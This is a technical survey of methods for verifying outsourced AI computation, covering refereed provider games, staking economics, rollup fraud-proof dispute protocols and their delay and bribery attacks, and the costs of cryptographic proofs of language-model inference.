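It is hard for a client to keep auditing after years without a fraud, because every audit looks like a waste of money. But a provider that notices the audits have stopped can start cheating. A client that hires an auditor also has to make sure the auditor does the work, since an auditor that always reports "no fault" without checking will nearly always be right.

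### Paying providers to betray each other

*Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) proposes the Minimal Refereed Mechanism, in which a client hires two providers and rewards either for exposing the other. Each provider privately commits to its answer, the number of steps and a Merkle root for the whole computation. If these match, the client pays both without checking anything. If they differ, the providers play a dispute game, in which a winner gets a larger payment and a loser gets nothing.

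Let *M* be the cost of the computation, *A* the most that an honest provider could spend on a dispute, and *b* a small profit. The client pays each provider *M* + *b* if their answers match, and otherwise pays the winner of the dispute 2(*M* + *A*) + 2*b*. If *M* is $10, *A* is $1 and *b* is $1, these payments are $11 and $24. If the two providers agree to make up an answer, each gets $11 for no work. But if one secretly does the computation, it wins the dispute and has at least $13 left after its costs, so both have a reason to break the agreement.

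Kong and colleagues prove that the only Nash equilibrium is for both providers to compute honestly, meaning that no other pair of strategies leaves each provider unable to gain by changing its own strategy alone. The client only has to referee a dispute game, while earlier schemes of this kind needed a client that could occasionally run the whole computation itself.

The proof assumes that the providers are rational and cannot make binding promises to each other. In the example, betrayal earns only $2 more than collusion, so an enforceable side deal with a $3 penalty would keep them colluding. A single owner of both providers could collect $22 for a made-up answer. If one provider does half of the computation and invents the rest, the other can win by computing just one step further, so honesty is not always the best response to dishonesty. Both providers also have to hash every step, which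 takes a lot of computation for a large model.

### When the stake shrinks

Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, study services such as EigenAI, where providers put up a stake through restaking, a system that lets deposits of ETH back other services as well. The usual security test looks at one round. If the service audits a share *a* of the work and takes a fraction *f* of the stake for each fraud it finds, cheating does not pay when

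*afS* ≥ *D*

Suppose a provider earns $1 per round and can save 25 cents by using a cheaper model. The service audits 1% of the work and takes 20% of the provider's stake when it detects fraud. With a $125 stake, the expected penalty is 25 cents, just enough to cancel the saving. But after one detected fraud, the stake falls to $100 and the expected penalty to 20 cents. The provider then gains an average of 5 cents per round by cheating, and this gain grows with each further detection because the stake keeps shrinking.

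Let δ be roughly the probability that the provider is still in business in the next round. Rearranged, Shang and colleagues' condition for long-run security is

*S* ≥ *D*/(*af*) + *D* × δ/(1 − δ)

The second term is what the provider could expect to save by cheating in all later rounds. It is needed because a provider can never lose more than its whole stake. With δ at 0.95, the provider can expect 19 more rounds, which raises the required stake by $4.75, or 3.8%. This increase is small, but Shang and colleagues count a whole day as one round. If every query is instead a separate chance to cheat and the provider expects to answer 10,000 more, the required stake is about $2,625, or 21 times the amount the one-round test gives.

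They also report that constant cheating would earn 5.4–8.2% more than honest work under settings like EigenAI's. That range looks too high, since their formula gives about 0.9% for the $125 stake.

Taking the whole stake after the first detected fraud would remove the problem, because the provider would also lose its future income. In the simulations, this made every form of cheating unprofitable. But if rounding differences can cause an audit to fail, an honest provider could lose its stake and future income by accident. Full penalties are therefore safer for services in which honest runs agree bit for bit.

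Shang and colleagues propose a milder alternative that audits providers more often after suspicious behaviour, penalises those with a bad record more heavily, and keeps a provider's stake locked for a while after it asks to leave. In a deliberately difficult simulation, this cut the profit from the strongest forms of cheating by 31–54%. Their basic model assumes an honest auditor, and they leave collusion and challengers' incentives as open problems.

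### Bribes and false identities

A provider that can gain more than its bond from a false answer may try to bribe the checkers not to challenge it. If the reward for a successful challenge is $400, the provider has to offer more than that to each checker who might find the fraud. A provider that stands to gain $10,000 could afford two dozen such bribes. It could put the money in a smart contract that pays out only if the challenge window closes without a challenge. Kong and colleagues' proof excludes binding deals of this kind.

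Letting strangers challenge results makes bribery harder, because the attacker doesn't know whom to pay. Koch and Reitwießner point out that even a member of a conspiracy to submit a false answer could challenge it from an anonymous account and collect part of the other members' deposits.

A provider can also challenge itself under a false name. If a successful challenger received the whole bond, a provider that saw a challenge coming could report its own fraud first and lose nothing. Mamageishvili and Felten note that real systems therefore destroy part of the bond. In the $800 example, a provider that challenges itself in time loses only the $400 that is destroyed, so that amount is the real deterrent.

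### Shared owners, data centres and software

Conway and colleagues calculate that ten independent checkers, each honest with probability one half, include at least one honest checker 99.9% of the time. The incentive proof in *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking language models, also treats each verifier's honesty as independent of the others'. If the ten checkers belong to two companies, each honest with probability one half, the figure falls to 75%. If they all rent machines in one data centre, and there is a 5% chance that an outage there lasts for the whole challenge window, adding checkers in the same building cannot reduce the risk that none can respond below 5%.

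Shared software is harder to avoid, because honest parties usually need the same library to get identical results. A fault in that library gives all of them the same wrong result, so no dispute arises, and a referee using the same code would confirm the error. Independently written software might reveal the fault, but it would bring back the rounding differences that the shared library removes. A defective memory chip, like those in EigenAI's tests, is less dangerous because it affects one machine and causes a visible mismatch.

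When all the providers collude, the referee receives matching answers, as it would if they were all honest. Agreement makes independent errors unlikely, but it isn't evidence against collusion. A client who thought there was a 5% chance that its two providers would agree on a false answer should still think so after seeing their answers match.

To learn more, the client needs evidence from outside the group. It could include jobs whose answers it already knows, if the providers cannot recognise them, or hire another provider without telling the first two. If a training run is too large to repeat, random spot checks would probably expose a group that cheated throughout the run but could easily miss one that tampered with a single step.

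## Delay, griefing and exhaustion of the honest party

An honest checker with the right answer can still lose if an attacker makes it run out of money or time. The attacker can file many false claims under different names, stay silent until its own clock runs out, stop the checker's messages from reaching the referee, or force the checker to pay for bonds, fees and computing. Some attackers may only want to delay a result. Blockchain developers call this griefing, which means paying to harm others without direct profit. Most research on these attacks concerns rollups, where a dispute can freeze billions of dollars.

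### The delay attack on Arbitrum's first protocol

Suppose a dispute takes 40 moves, 20 by each side, and the referee allows a week for every move because an attacker might censor an honest message for that long. The attacker can wait a week before each of its own moves and delay the result by 20 weeks. A chess clock prevents this by giving each side a total of about a week for all its moves. That is enough time for the honest side to withstand a week of censorship, however the attacker spreads it out, and it limits the attacker's own stalling to about a week. Arbitrum's first protocol used such clocks, which limited any single dispute to two challenge periods.

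The clocks did not limit the number of disputes, though. Each party played one opponent at a time, and a party that lost was eliminated. Alvarez and colleagues describe how an attacker with *N* accounts could exploit this. One account posts a bond on a false result, and the other *N* − 1 post bonds on the correct one. If the attacker can control the order of messages on Ethereum, it can make the account backing the false result face all its allies before it meets an honest party. Each ally uses up as much time as it can and then loses on purpose. The delay is about 2*N* challenge periods, so with one-week periods, an attacker with 12 accounts could hold up withdrawals for almost half a year and would lose all 12 bonds.

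Running all the disputes at once would avoid the delay but multiply the work, since every honest party has to defend its own claim. Ten honest parties and 100 dishonest ones would have 1,000 disputes. Because of the delay attack, Arbitrum restricted disputes to a fixed list of parties until it adopted BoLD, its current protocol.

### Why a commitment to the whole history helps

The delay attack works because the attacker's allies commit only to the final result and can then lie about the steps before it. Nehab and Teixeira prevent this with the commitment to the whole history described earlier, which they call a computation hash. For the program that runs 3, 6, 7, 14, the tree of state hashes looks like this, with the last state repeated to fill the fourth place:

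```
      computation hash
         /        \
        g          h
       / \        / \
      6   7     14   14
```

An attacker who posts the correct computation hash to sabotage it cannot lie to the referee, because only *g* and *h* combine to give that root. The attacker can stay silent, but anyone else who has run the program can send *g* and *h* before the deadline.

It therefore no longer matters who makes a move. Strangers can defend the same claim without trusting each other, and one can take over if another goes offline. The honest side needs only one bond for its main claim, however many people defend it. The computation hash also makes knockout tournaments safe.

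To reduce hashing, Nehab and Teixeira's system and BoLD both start from a coarse record of the computation's states. Two parties who agree on the coarse record may still disagree on a finer one, so an attacker can make new false claims at every level.

### Four ways to deal with many false claims

In Optimism's game, a claim is the hash of a single state, not a computation hash. Anyone can attack or defend any claim, but every move requires a bond. The honest party has to answer all the false claims in parallel.

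BoLD also handles all claims at once, but it uses computation hashes. Each claim has a timer that runs while no rival claim opposes it, and the referee combines these timers to decide the winner. A dispute ends within two challenge periods, no matter how many false claims there are. However, a false claim at one level can force the honest side to post a bond at the next level down, where the attacker need not spend anything. To make attackers spend a given multiple of what defenders spend, each level's bond must be roughly that multiple of the bond at the level below. Arbitrum set its three bonds so that an attacker has to spend $6.46 for every dollar of defence. A ratio of 1,000 would require a bond of about a million ETH.

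Nehab and Teixeira's Permissionless Refereed Tournaments use a knockout format. Against *N* false claims, the correct one needs to win at most log₂(1 + *N*) matches, rounded up. In a test on the 10-billion-instruction electricity program, one honest participant beat 300 dishonest ones in nine rounds, which took 128 minutes with all participants sharing one server.

That test had no censorship and left no time for it. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that if each round had to allow for a week of censorship, eight false claims could delay a single-level tournament by five weeks, compared with two weeks for BoLD. With several levels, each match contains a smaller tournament. An attacker who enters four false claims in every tournament of a three-level system could delay the result by 27 weeks, at a cost of fewer than 80 bonds.

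*Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) keeps the tournament but allows one week in total for censorship across the whole dispute.

1. The referee puts the claims into groups of up to four. Within a group, every claim plays every other claim at the same time.
2. Each round lasts 18 hours, which allows two hours for the moves and eight hours of slack for each side.
3. A claim that does not win its group gets a mark against it but stays in, because the referee cannot tell whether its defenders chose silence or an attacker censored them.
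4. The referee forms new groups from claims with similar numbers of marks and starts another round.
5. A claim with 21 marks is out. An attacker has to censor the honest side for at least eight hours to give the correct claim one mark, so 21 marks would take a full week of censorship.

The grouping rule in item 4 stops the attacker from sacrificing half its claims to keep the other half free of marks. Dave also needs only one level. The parties hash the state after each large step, which may contain many machine instructions. The referee settles the last disputed step by checking a zero-knowledge proof instead of executing the step.

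Nehab and colleagues say that a dispute takes two to five challenge periods. This range assumes that nobody censors messages. With a million false claims, their tables give about 35 days without censorship and 50 days, or just over seven periods, if the attacker uses its full week of censorship.

They also estimate that the honest party needs at least 51% of what the attacker spends under Optimism's rules, and 13.4% under BoLD's. The figure for BoLD looks slightly low. Arbitrum's ratio of 6.46 to 1 works out at 15.5%, while 13.4% would be the defender's share of both sides' spending combined. For an attacker who spends 3 million ETH, the four designs compare like this:

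| | Bond for a claim | Honest party's other spending | Length of a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.08 ETH, with further bonds for each move | about 1.5 million ETH | 7 days, plus up to about 10 days of extensions |
| BoLD, three levels | 3,600 ETH | about 460,000 ETH | 1 week, or 2 with censorship |
| Permissionless Refereed Tournaments, one level | 1 ETH | 1 ETH | 22 weeks, or 23 with censorship |
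| Dave | 3 ETH | 7 ETH | 5 weeks, or 7 with censorship |

The honest side must be able to raise these amounts during the dispute, though if it wins it gets its bonds back and can recover its costs from the losers. Nehab and Teixeira, who designed both of the systems in which the amount is small, work for Cartesi, a rollup project that competes with Arbitrum. The 51% figure for Optimism also comes from their paper. Alvarez and colleagues left Optimism's game out of their comparison because they knew of no analysis of its security.

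### The reply from Arbitrum's side

BoLD's designers work at Offchain Labs, the company that developed Arbitrum. In *Fraud Proof Protocols*, Shoup, one of the designers, objects to comparisons between Dave and three-level BoLD because Dave avoids extra levels by relying on zero-knowledge proofs, and BoLD could do the same. Shoup then calculates what a defender would need in single-level BoLD.

Let *T* be the attacker's budget, *B* the bond for each claim and *P* the cost of defeating one false claim. The attacker can afford *T*/*B* claims, so the defender needs at most

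*C* = (*T*/*B*) × *P* + *B*

A small bond lets the attacker make many claims, while a large one is expensive for the defender too. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives

*B* = √(*TP*) and *C* = 2√(*TP*)

Shoup puts *P* at 1.3 ETH, enough to pay for 26 halvings at 500,000 gas each and a final proof check at 300,000 gas, assuming a gas price of 10⁻⁷ ETH. If the attacker's budget *T* is 3 million ETH, the best bond is about 2,000 ETH and the defender needs about 4,000 ETH, or 1/750 of the attacker's budget. The defender's budget has to double each time the attacker's quadruples.

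This is far less than the 460,000 ETH in the table, but still 400 times what Dave's defender needs. The figure also applies to a version of BoLD that Arbitrum has not deployed.

Shoup's objection about delay is stronger. In Dave, a single false claim with a bond of 3 ETH can prolong the process by 1.75 days without any censorship, while in BoLD it adds only a few hours. For Dave, Shoup assumes ten-hour rounds, which Nehab and colleagues propose as an improvement but have not fully analysed. With the 18-hour rounds described above, 21 rounds take 15.75 days, almost nine days longer than the usual week.

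The bond should at least cover the harm this delay does to users. If everyone wanted to withdraw at once, about a million ETH would be stuck on Arbitrum for 1.75 days, which would cost users around 200 ETH at 5% annual interest. In a later comment, Shoup estimates the cost at 1.4 ETH for average withdrawals, but 24 ETH if an attacker times the delay to catch a single withdrawal of 100,000 ETH. A 3 ETH bond therefore covers the harm from delaying average withdrawals but is too low to cover a targeted delay of a very large one.

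To cap the defender's costs, Shoup also proposes that the defender stop playing the dispute game after about ten false claims and post a zero-knowledge proof for the whole hour of rollup transactions. The defender would then never need more than about 1.8 ETH. This works for a rollup because proving an hour of its transactions takes fairly little computation, but proving a large training run would take far more computation than the training itself.

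### Bribing block producers

Rollups set their challenge periods to guard against censorship by an attacker who controls enough of Ethereum to decide which blocks count. An attacker may find it easier to bribe whoever assembles the next block to leave a message out. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025) models this bribery as a series of auctions.

In each block, the defender offers a fee to include its next message. The attacker sees the offer and can match it to keep the message out. Whoever wins the block pays its own bid. The defender has to win *N* of the *T* blocks in the challenge period. If *D* is the defender's budget and *A* the attacker's, the attacker can guarantee a win exactly when

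*A* ≥ *D* × (*T* − *N* + 1)/*N*

The defender's best plan is to offer *D*/*N* in every block until it has placed all its messages. To stop it, the attacker must match that offer in *T* − *N* + 1 blocks. The defender has the advantage because it pays only for the few blocks it wins, while the attacker must pay in nearly every block.

A week contains about 50,000 Ethereum blocks, and an honest party in BoLD needs to place up to about 60 messages. If an attacker could steal $10 billion and was willing to spend that much on bribes, the defender would need about $12 million. Berger and colleagues also consider two ways in which the defender could manage with less:

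- About 2% of block producers use Ethereum's default software, which simply takes the messages with the highest fees. To keep a message out of their blocks, the attacker has to fill the whole block with better-paying messages, at about 60 times the defender's cost. This reduces the defender's budget to $5.6 million.
- Under a proposed change to Ethereum, around 20 participants could each get a message into a block. The attacker would have to bribe all of them, which brings the defender's budget below $1 million.

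Three of the paper's four writers work at Offchain Labs, but the formula applies to any protocol with a known number of blocks and messages. The model favours the attacker, who sees every bid first, but it leaves out attackers who open several disputes at once. BoLD allows this, and it could force the defender to send more messages.

By the same formula, a shorter challenge window raises the amount a challenger must be ready to offer. opML's developers suggest a window of ten minutes, or about 50 blocks. For a fraud worth $10,000, a challenger with a single message to place would have to be ready to offer $200, compared with 20 cents if the window were a week.

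### Frivolous disputes over a training run

Alvarez and colleagues assume that a defender usually spends much less on computing than on blockchain fees. This is reasonable for a rollup, since the heaviest computation in Arbitrum's tests cost about $2.50. In a dispute over training, however, the honest provider spends more on computing than on fees, because it has to restore an old checkpoint and re-run part of the training. A dishonest challenger needs no graphics processors because it can make up its hashes.

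The position of the challenger's first false hash determines how much work the provider has to redo. If the challenger invents every hash, the parties disagree from the first step, and the provider only has to repeat that step. To force a longer re-run, the challenger needs the true hashes up to a point just before the provider's next checkpoint. It can copy them instead of computing them if the provider publishes a hash for every step, as Open-1B's developers did to help volunteers check their work.

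This example uses invented prices. A provider spends $1 million training a model with 8 billion parameters for four weeks. It commits to the hash of every step and keeps 20 checkpoints, so one dispute can make it re-run up to 5% of the training, at a cost of $50,000. An attacker files 20 false claims, each with a $10,000 bond. Each claim first differs from the true training history near the end of a different interval between checkpoints.

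| | Attacker loses | Provider spends on re-running | Time needed on the original hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 disputes, 20 checkpoints | $200,000 | $1,000,000 | 4 weeks |
| Knockout tournament, 20 checkpoints | $200,000 | $250,000 | 1 week |
| 20 disputes, 800 checkpoints | $200,000 | $25,000 | 17 hours |

In the first row, the provider has to pay for the whole training run again, and the attacker's lost bonds cover only a fifth of the cost. If the referee ran all the disputes in parallel, as in BoLD, and allowed only enough time for one re-run, the provider would need 20 times its original hardware to respond. In a knockout tournament, the provider plays five matches instead of 20, so its costs fall by three quarters. Tournaments may therefore suit training better than they suit rollups, especially if the referee is a trusted company and the rounds need no extra week to allow for censorship.

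Keeping more checkpoints helps further. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing 20 checkpoints with their optimizer state costs about $40 a month, and storing 800 costs about $1,500. The provider has to keep them until the last possible dispute has ended, but even several months of storage would cost much less than re-running a twentieth of the training once.

The other costs of being ready for a dispute are larger. Hashing every step took 5–21% of the running time in Open-1B's tests. At that rate, it would cost $50,000 to $210,000 here, even if nobody objected. The provider also needs access to suitable hardware throughout the dispute. Reserving the original machines for a five-week dispute would cost $1.25 million, more than the training itself. Renting them only when needed is cheaper, but the provider may miss a deadline if no suitable machines are free.

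The bond for a claim should at least cover the work that a frivolous claim can cause, which in this example is $50,000 with 20 checkpoints and $1,250 with 800. A $50,000 bond would exclude many of the outsiders who might notice a real fraud. A client can avoid the problem of false identities by hiring two named providers and admitting nobody else. A dishonest provider can then force only one dispute, which costs the honest provider at most $50,000 in re-running.

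## Costs and guarantees compared with cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof needs no challenger, so it avoids the stalling, bribery and false claims that target honest challengers. The provider sends its result with a proof that it followed the agreed program, and the client checks the proof on its own. In November 2026, two new provers reduced the computation needed for a large language model proof to less than a hundred times that of an ordinary run, so proofs are now a realistic alternative to dispute games for some jobs.

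### How a proof replaces the second run

Checking a matrix product takes less work than computing it. Suppose the provider multiplies the earlier matrix, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by the column (5, 6) and claims the result is (17, 40) instead of the correct (17, 39). The client picks two random numbers, say 3 and 7, and adds 3 times the first row to 7 times the second, which gives the row (24, 34). Multiplying this row by the column gives 24 × 5 + 34 × 6 = 324. Combining the claimed results in the same way gives 3 × 17 + 7 × 40 = 331. The two numbers differ, so the claim is false.

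Checking the product of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices with Freivalds' test takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion to recompute the product. The test saves nothing when the second matrix has only one column. If the client works with remainders modulo a prime of about two billion, a false product passes with a probability of at most about one in two billion.

A prover does extra work that an ordinary run does not need, because it has to convince a client who has neither the weights nor the intermediate results. It commits to both, writes each operation as an equation between committed numbers, and uses random numbers to merge billions of equations into a few that the client can check. Functions such as the exponential do not reduce to a few additions and multiplications, so for these the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in an agreed table. *Sable*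 (Solberg, 2026) counts about 117 billion committed numbers and 108 billion table lookups for 4,096 tokens in a model with 32 billion parameters.

### Prover costs in late 2026

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the AI company developed with researchers at several universities and firms. Here it is beside Solberg's system, Sable, and zkLLM, an earlier system from 2024:

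| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time | Time per token | Multiple of ordinary inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | one A100 | 803 s for 2,048 tokens | 0.39 s | not given |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | one RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 0.023 s | about 90 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | one H100, 24 processor cores | 223 s for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 0.009 s | 72–94 |

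The proving times come from Solberg. The last figure for FlashProve comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token, so its proofs take far less computation than one would expect from its total size. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds for FlashProve and 19 for Sable. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents.

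Estimates from 2025 were usually far higher. In *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025) put the overhead of cryptographic proofs at 1,000 to 10,000 times the original computation. A preprint from the same year, cited in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, gives 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on one processor core. In early 2026, Anchuri and colleagues still put the extra time at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters.

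Several changes reduced the time and memory needed for proving. Sable works with 31-bit numbers, which fit in a single machine word, while zkLLM needs numbers many times longer. Sable also runs nearly the whole prover on the GPU and processes the model layer by layer, so the intermediate results never all have to fit in memory at once. Per parameter and token, it is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, although part of that gain comes from a newer GPU.

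Both new systems prove that the provider ran an integer version of the model. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions in a test text, and scores 81.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original. The client can be sure that the provider ran this version, but it performs slightly worse than the model the developer trained.

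Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, points out a further problem for providers who serve the ordinary model and prove the integer version afterwards. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the two versions may choose different tokens, and an honest provider then has no valid proof to give. These failures can also leak information about values the proof is supposed to hide. To avoid this, the provider has to serve the integer model itself, so rounding is a problem for proofs as well as for dispute games.

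According to Solberg, each FlashProve proof checks only one token of a reply by default, the most likely one after the given text. An optional setting checks every token with a looser test, but neither setting checks random sampling. Sable covers every token, including the sampling and the decision to stop.

Proofs of training are much further from being practical. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof of training and reports that proving a challenge of 512 tokens takes from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Open-1B was trained on 400 billion tokens and is about 13 times as large as the smaller of these models. Even at the smaller model's speed, proving all of Open-1B's training this way would take about 390 years on the same hardware, while a single H100 could repeat the whole training run in about 2.4 years.

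### The methods side by side

| | Two hired providers (Verde) | Optimistic verification (opML, TAO) | Cryptographic proof (FlashProve, Sable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the client assumes | one provider is honest | an honest challenger is watching and can get its messages through | the proof system and its software are sound |
| Who must act | both providers | a challenger, before the window closes | the provider alone |
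| Time until the result is final | the slower of the two runs | the challenge window, from ten minutes to a week | about 2–4 minutes for the examples above |
| Cost when everyone is honest | two runs | one run, plus any audits | about 70–95 runs |
| Cost of a dispute | re-running part of the job, and one operator for the referee | for TAO, about one more run for the challenger | none |
| Secrecy | both providers see the weights and inputs | every challenger sees them | FlashProve hides the weights but Sable does not, and the provider sees the prompt |
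| Arithmetic | floating point in a fixed order | integers, exact software arithmetic, or floating point within a tolerance | integers |
| Largest language model shown | 8 billion parameters | 8 billion, with an unmeasured 13-billion run | 400 billion |

The model sizes in the last row are the reverse of what the overheads suggest. Dispute games add little computation to a normal run, but published tests have used only small models, while cryptographic proofs, which need far more computation, have reached 400 billion parameters. This is probably because of who ran the tests. Anthropic had the resources for a large demonstration, and nothing in Verde or TAO prevents a dispute over a model of that size if the challenger has the hardware.

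Secrecy is a firmer limit, because a company that sells access to a closed model will not give its weights to strangers so that they can challenge its answers. Song therefore concludes that refereed delegation does not suit a single closed provider serving the public. The company could license the weights to one trusted auditor, but customers would then have to trust that the auditor was honest and careful.

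### What the cryptography has to withstand

Bisection needs only a hash function that binds each party to its data. FlashProve and Sable rely on a stronger assumption about their hash functions. In an interactive proof, the client sends random numbers after the provider has made its commitments. To produce a proof that anyone can check later, the provider instead computes these numbers by hashing its commitments, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The security argument for this method treats the hash as a truly random function.

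A dishonest prover can try many commitments, hoping to get convenient random numbers. Solberg calculates an error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, so even 2⁶⁰ attempts would succeed with a probability of about 2⁻⁴³.

Some other systems use elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break. One is the scheme in *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), which proves randomly chosen parts of a model. It also needs public parameters from a trusted setup, and anyone who kept the secret numbers used to generate them could prove false statements. Lim and Yong generated their parameters locally, which is adequate for benchmarks but not for real use.

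Software errors may be a greater danger than broken cryptography. FlashProve's team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and released a slow reference verifier written in Lean. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code match exactly. Rollups face a similar risk from errors in the contract that executes the last disputed step.

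### When a proof is worth its price

Let *C* be the cost of one ordinary run and *m* the cost of a proof as a multiple of *C*. The optimistic scheme runs the job with reproducible software, which multiplies the cost by *k*, and audits a share *a* of jobs by repeating them. Disputes occur with probability *p* and cost *D* runs each. The result also holds up something worth *V*, such as a payment, for an extra time *T*, at an interest rate *r*. The costs are then

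optimistic: *C*(*k* + *ak* + *pD*) + *VrT*

proof: *C*(1 + *m*)

and the two are equal when

*V* = *C*(1 + *m* − *k* − *ak* − *pD*) / (*rT*)

Take a request of 4,096 tokens with Sable's multiplier of 90. The proof costs 6.4 cents, so an ordinary run costs about 0.07 cents. Suppose reproducible software adds 5%, the client audits 1% of jobs, and one job in 10,000 leads to a dispute that costs three runs. The optimistic scheme then costs 1.06 runs before any waiting, and the proof costs 91. At 5% annual interest, and after subtracting the two minutes that the proof itself takes, the break-even values are:

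| Challenge window | Value held up at break-even | As a multiple of the cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $83,000 | 116 million |
| 1 day | $470 | 660,000 |
| 1 week | $67 | 94,000 |

The choice between a proof and a waiting period depends mainly on how much value is held up and for how long. Auditing every job instead of 1% of them, or using software that runs at half speed, would change these thresholds by only about 1%, and disputes are too rare to affect them much. A contract that releases $10,000 on a model's answer should use a proof if the alternative is to wait a week, but not if it is to wait ten minutes. If the proof multiplier fell to 10, the one-week threshold would drop from $67 to about $7.

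For expensive computations, waiting tends to cost less than a proof. Even if a proof for a $1 million training run cost only 90 times as much as the run, a one-week wait would have to tie up about $94 billion before the proof was cheaper.

The formula leaves out undetected fraud. If one request in a thousand returned an undetected false answer, and each of those answers did $64 of harm on average, the loss would be 6.4 cents per request, enough to pay for a proof every time. The omission matters most for small jobs, because checkers have little reason to check them.

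A client that can hire two providers also avoids the wait, because it accepts the answer as soon as the two agree. It pays for about 2.1 runs instead of 91. At present prices, whether to use a proof for such a job depends less on cost than on whether a second party may see the model and whether the client believes that at least one of the two providers is honest.

### A proof for the disputed step only

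The parties can also play a normal dispute game and prove only its last step. Dave does this for rollups, and TAO requires a proof when an operator's output falls outside the theoretical rounding limit. If a network has 5,000 operators of equal size, and proving one takes a thousand times as much computation as running it, the proof takes a fifth of the computation of a full run. The referee no longer needs a GPU or the operator's large tensors, and with a zero-knowledge proof it doesn't see the disputed numbers.

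Lim and Yong's scheme could support disputes of this kind. The provider divides the model into chunks and commits to the numbers that pass between them. A challenger that ran the same integer model could compare these commitments with its own, find the first chunk where they differ, and demand a proof of that chunk. In their test on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, proving five chunks took 1,259 seconds, or about four minutes each. But their prototype has no dispute service with deadlines, and the provider would have to keep its intermediate results until the dispute window closed.

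A false result still stands if nobody challenges it. A challenger needs the weights and the input to find the error, so the proof hides them only from the referee.

### Proving or opening a random sample

Lim and Yong's own protocol needs no challenger. The provider first commits to all the numbers passed between chunks. The client then picks some chunks at random, and the provider proves those along with the first and last. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving seven of the 47 chunks took 277 seconds, while proving all of them took 1,256 seconds.

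If *b* of the *M* chunks open to random selection are false and the client picks *s*, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (*M* − *b* choose *s*) / (*M* choose *s*)

The 70-billion-parameter test had 163 chunks, and the client picked three of the 161 open to selection. The client would therefore have a 3/161 chance, or 1.9%, of finding a single false chunk. With 20 picks the chance would be 12.4%, or 66% if eight chunks were false. Swapping in a cheaper model would make nearly every chunk false and almost certainly fail the check, but a provider that tampered with one layer would usually go undetected. In a dispute game, one honest challenger would always catch the same tampering.

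The client or a public source of randomness must supply the random choice after the provider has committed. If the provider could derive the choice from its own commitments, it could keep altering them until the sample missed the false chunk. This would take 1.02 attempts on average in the 70-billion-parameter setting.

Song's FlashProve-Next also samples, but it checks the ordinary floating-point computation within a rounding tolerance instead of an integer version. If a share σ of the work is wrong, *k* random checks miss it with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. With σ at one half and 105 checks, that is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, low enough that a provider is unlikely to succeed even with 2⁶⁴ retries. The system makes 105 checks in each of three groups, or 315 in total. By design, it doesn't guarantee detection if a provider skips less than half of the work in a group. Lowering this threshold to 10% takes 2,073 checks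 in total, which makes the proof about 6.6 times as much work.

Song argues that common ways of saving money, such as using a smaller model, make far more than half of the work incorrect. The tests so far are small. Proving a reply from a 0.6-billion-parameter model took 450 seconds on one GPU, with 153 checks and a weaker security target. Song has not yet proved that the faster version of the prover keeps the weights secret. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model layer by layer, measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 and extrapolated to GPT-2.

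Anchuri and colleagues replace the cryptographic proof with spot checks. The provider puts the intermediate results of a run into a Merkle tree and opens a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. This cuts the provider's extra time from minutes to milliseconds, but security then depends on the observation that neural networks which behave differently also have clearly different intermediate results. Tests on an image classifier and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model support this, and several attempts to forge intermediate results failed. A cleverer forgery might still succeed, whereas forging a cryptographic proof would require breaking its underlying mathematics.

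The same paper offers a refereed version with two competing servers, which replaces the statistical assumption with one honest server.

### Trusted hardware with occasional proofs

Chan and colleagues combine three methods. A trusted execution environment signs each answer, so the user can act on it at once. Challengers can dispute the answer during a window, and the provider must also produce zero-knowledge proofs for a random share ρ of answers. The average cost per answer is

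cost of the run in the sealed chip + ρ × cost of a proof

They claim that proving 1% of answers keeps 99% of normal speed. This conflicts with their own estimate that a proof takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as a run, which means that proving 1% of answers would add the equivalent of 10 to 100 runs per answer on average. Even if a proof took only 90 times as much computation as a run, the total would nearly double. The detailed algorithm needs less computation because it proves only one answer from each selected batch, but if 1% of batches are selected and each has 100 answers, a given answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being checked. The reported performance comes from simulations.

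A user who acts on an answer immediately has only the chip maker's assurance that it is right. Disputes and random proofs can lead to penalties for a provider that breaks the chip's protection, but they may come too late for that user. Disputes also conflict with the scheme's privacy, because a challenger needs the prompt to repeat the run, and the scheme encrypts prompts so that only the sealed chip can read them.

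### Proving only the private part of a model

Many companies add a small private component to a public model. Such a company could prove the private component cryptographically and leave the public part open to challenge. If the private component does 2% of the computation, and proving a computation takes 90 times as much computation as running it, the total is 1 + 0.02 × 90 = 2.8 times the computation of a single run. The client gets a cryptographic guarantee for the private component, but an error in the public part stands unless an honest challenger objects.

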